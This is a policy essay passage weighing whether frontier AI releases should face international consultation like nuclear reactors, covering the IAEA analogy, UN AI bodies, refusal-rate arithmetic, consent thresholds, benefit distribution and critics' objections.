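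OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI systems might eventually need something like the IAEA. IAEA inspectors mainly verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the agency does not license power reactors. An AI agency with the same powers would therefore leave release decisions with the developer's home state.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The dialogue brings governments and other participants together to discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI.

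The panel can give a small country evidence that it could not produce itself, and the country can raise objections in the dialogue. But the panel cannot demand access to a model or prescribe policy, and the dialogue cannot delay a release. An annual report is also too infrequent to assess models that developers replace every few months. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention goes further by legally requiring its parties to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not give other states a right to be consulted before a release.

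### How well the reactor comparison fits

| | Nuclear reactor | Model on the developer's servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Required by national law | Mostly the developer's decision, with informal government control in the US | Mostly the developer's decision |
| Probability estimates | A calculated accident frequency, with large uncertainty | Tests of capabilities and safeguards, but no accepted frequency of harm | The same tests, but users can remove the safeguards |
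| States exposed | Those that fallout could reach | Almost all | Almost all |
| Speed | Years from application to operation | Often weeks or months from testing to release | Often weeks or months |
| Reversibility | The plant can close, but fallout remains | The developer can withdraw the model, but not undo harm | None once people have copied the files |
| Spread of benefits | Mostly the host state and its electricity market | Wherever the developer offers access | Anyone with enough computing power |

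The comparison with nuclear risk is weakest on probability. A refusal rate of 91.5% can overstate a model's safety because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may close the account first. Attackers also search deliberately for the weakest point, whereas a pipe fails through wear. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) nevertheless recommends that companies use risk estimates to help set their capability thresholds, though it considers the estimates too unreliable to decide releases alone.

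There are too many states to require consent from all of them. If each of the other 192 UN members independently had only a 1% chance of refusing, all of them would agree about 15% of the time. Even consultation could be too slow. The Commission's articles give a neighbour up to six months to reply, while OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 within about three months. A useful procedure would have to finish within weeks, or cover a company's safety policy rather than each model.

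AI's benefits are spread much more widely than a reactor's. A programmer in Kenya can run an open model for the price of the computing, and may gain more from it than someone in the country where it was developed. Hansson's test is whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it, and many open models might do better on it than the Ostrovets plant. A model that only American organisations may use does worse, because foreigners cannot use it to protect themselves from the vulnerabilities it finds.

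Critics have good reasons to resist the nuclear comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to prevent the spread of AI would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more fragile. They prefer to strengthen defences where harm might occur. Unlike a reactor, which has one main purpose, a general model may help both doctors and hackers, so blocking it sacrifices many beneficial uses to prevent a few harmful ones. The Commons committee cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

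The US government told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. It has reason to worry that China would use a right of objection to delay American models, and China has the same worry about the United States delaying Chinese models. A state with no leading developer might also object to protect its own companies. These risks are a strong argument against a veto but a weaker one against a short consultation, since the home state can reject a self-interested objection.

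Supporters can make the comparison without claiming that AI accidents resemble reactor accidents. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) identifies three problems that make release decisions hard to leave to developers: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, it is difficult to prevent misuse of a released model, and it is difficult to stop its capabilities from spreading. All three can affect people who live far from the developer. The case for giving these people a say is strongest before a company publishes the weights of a model more dangerous than any already available, because neither the company nor its government can undo the release.
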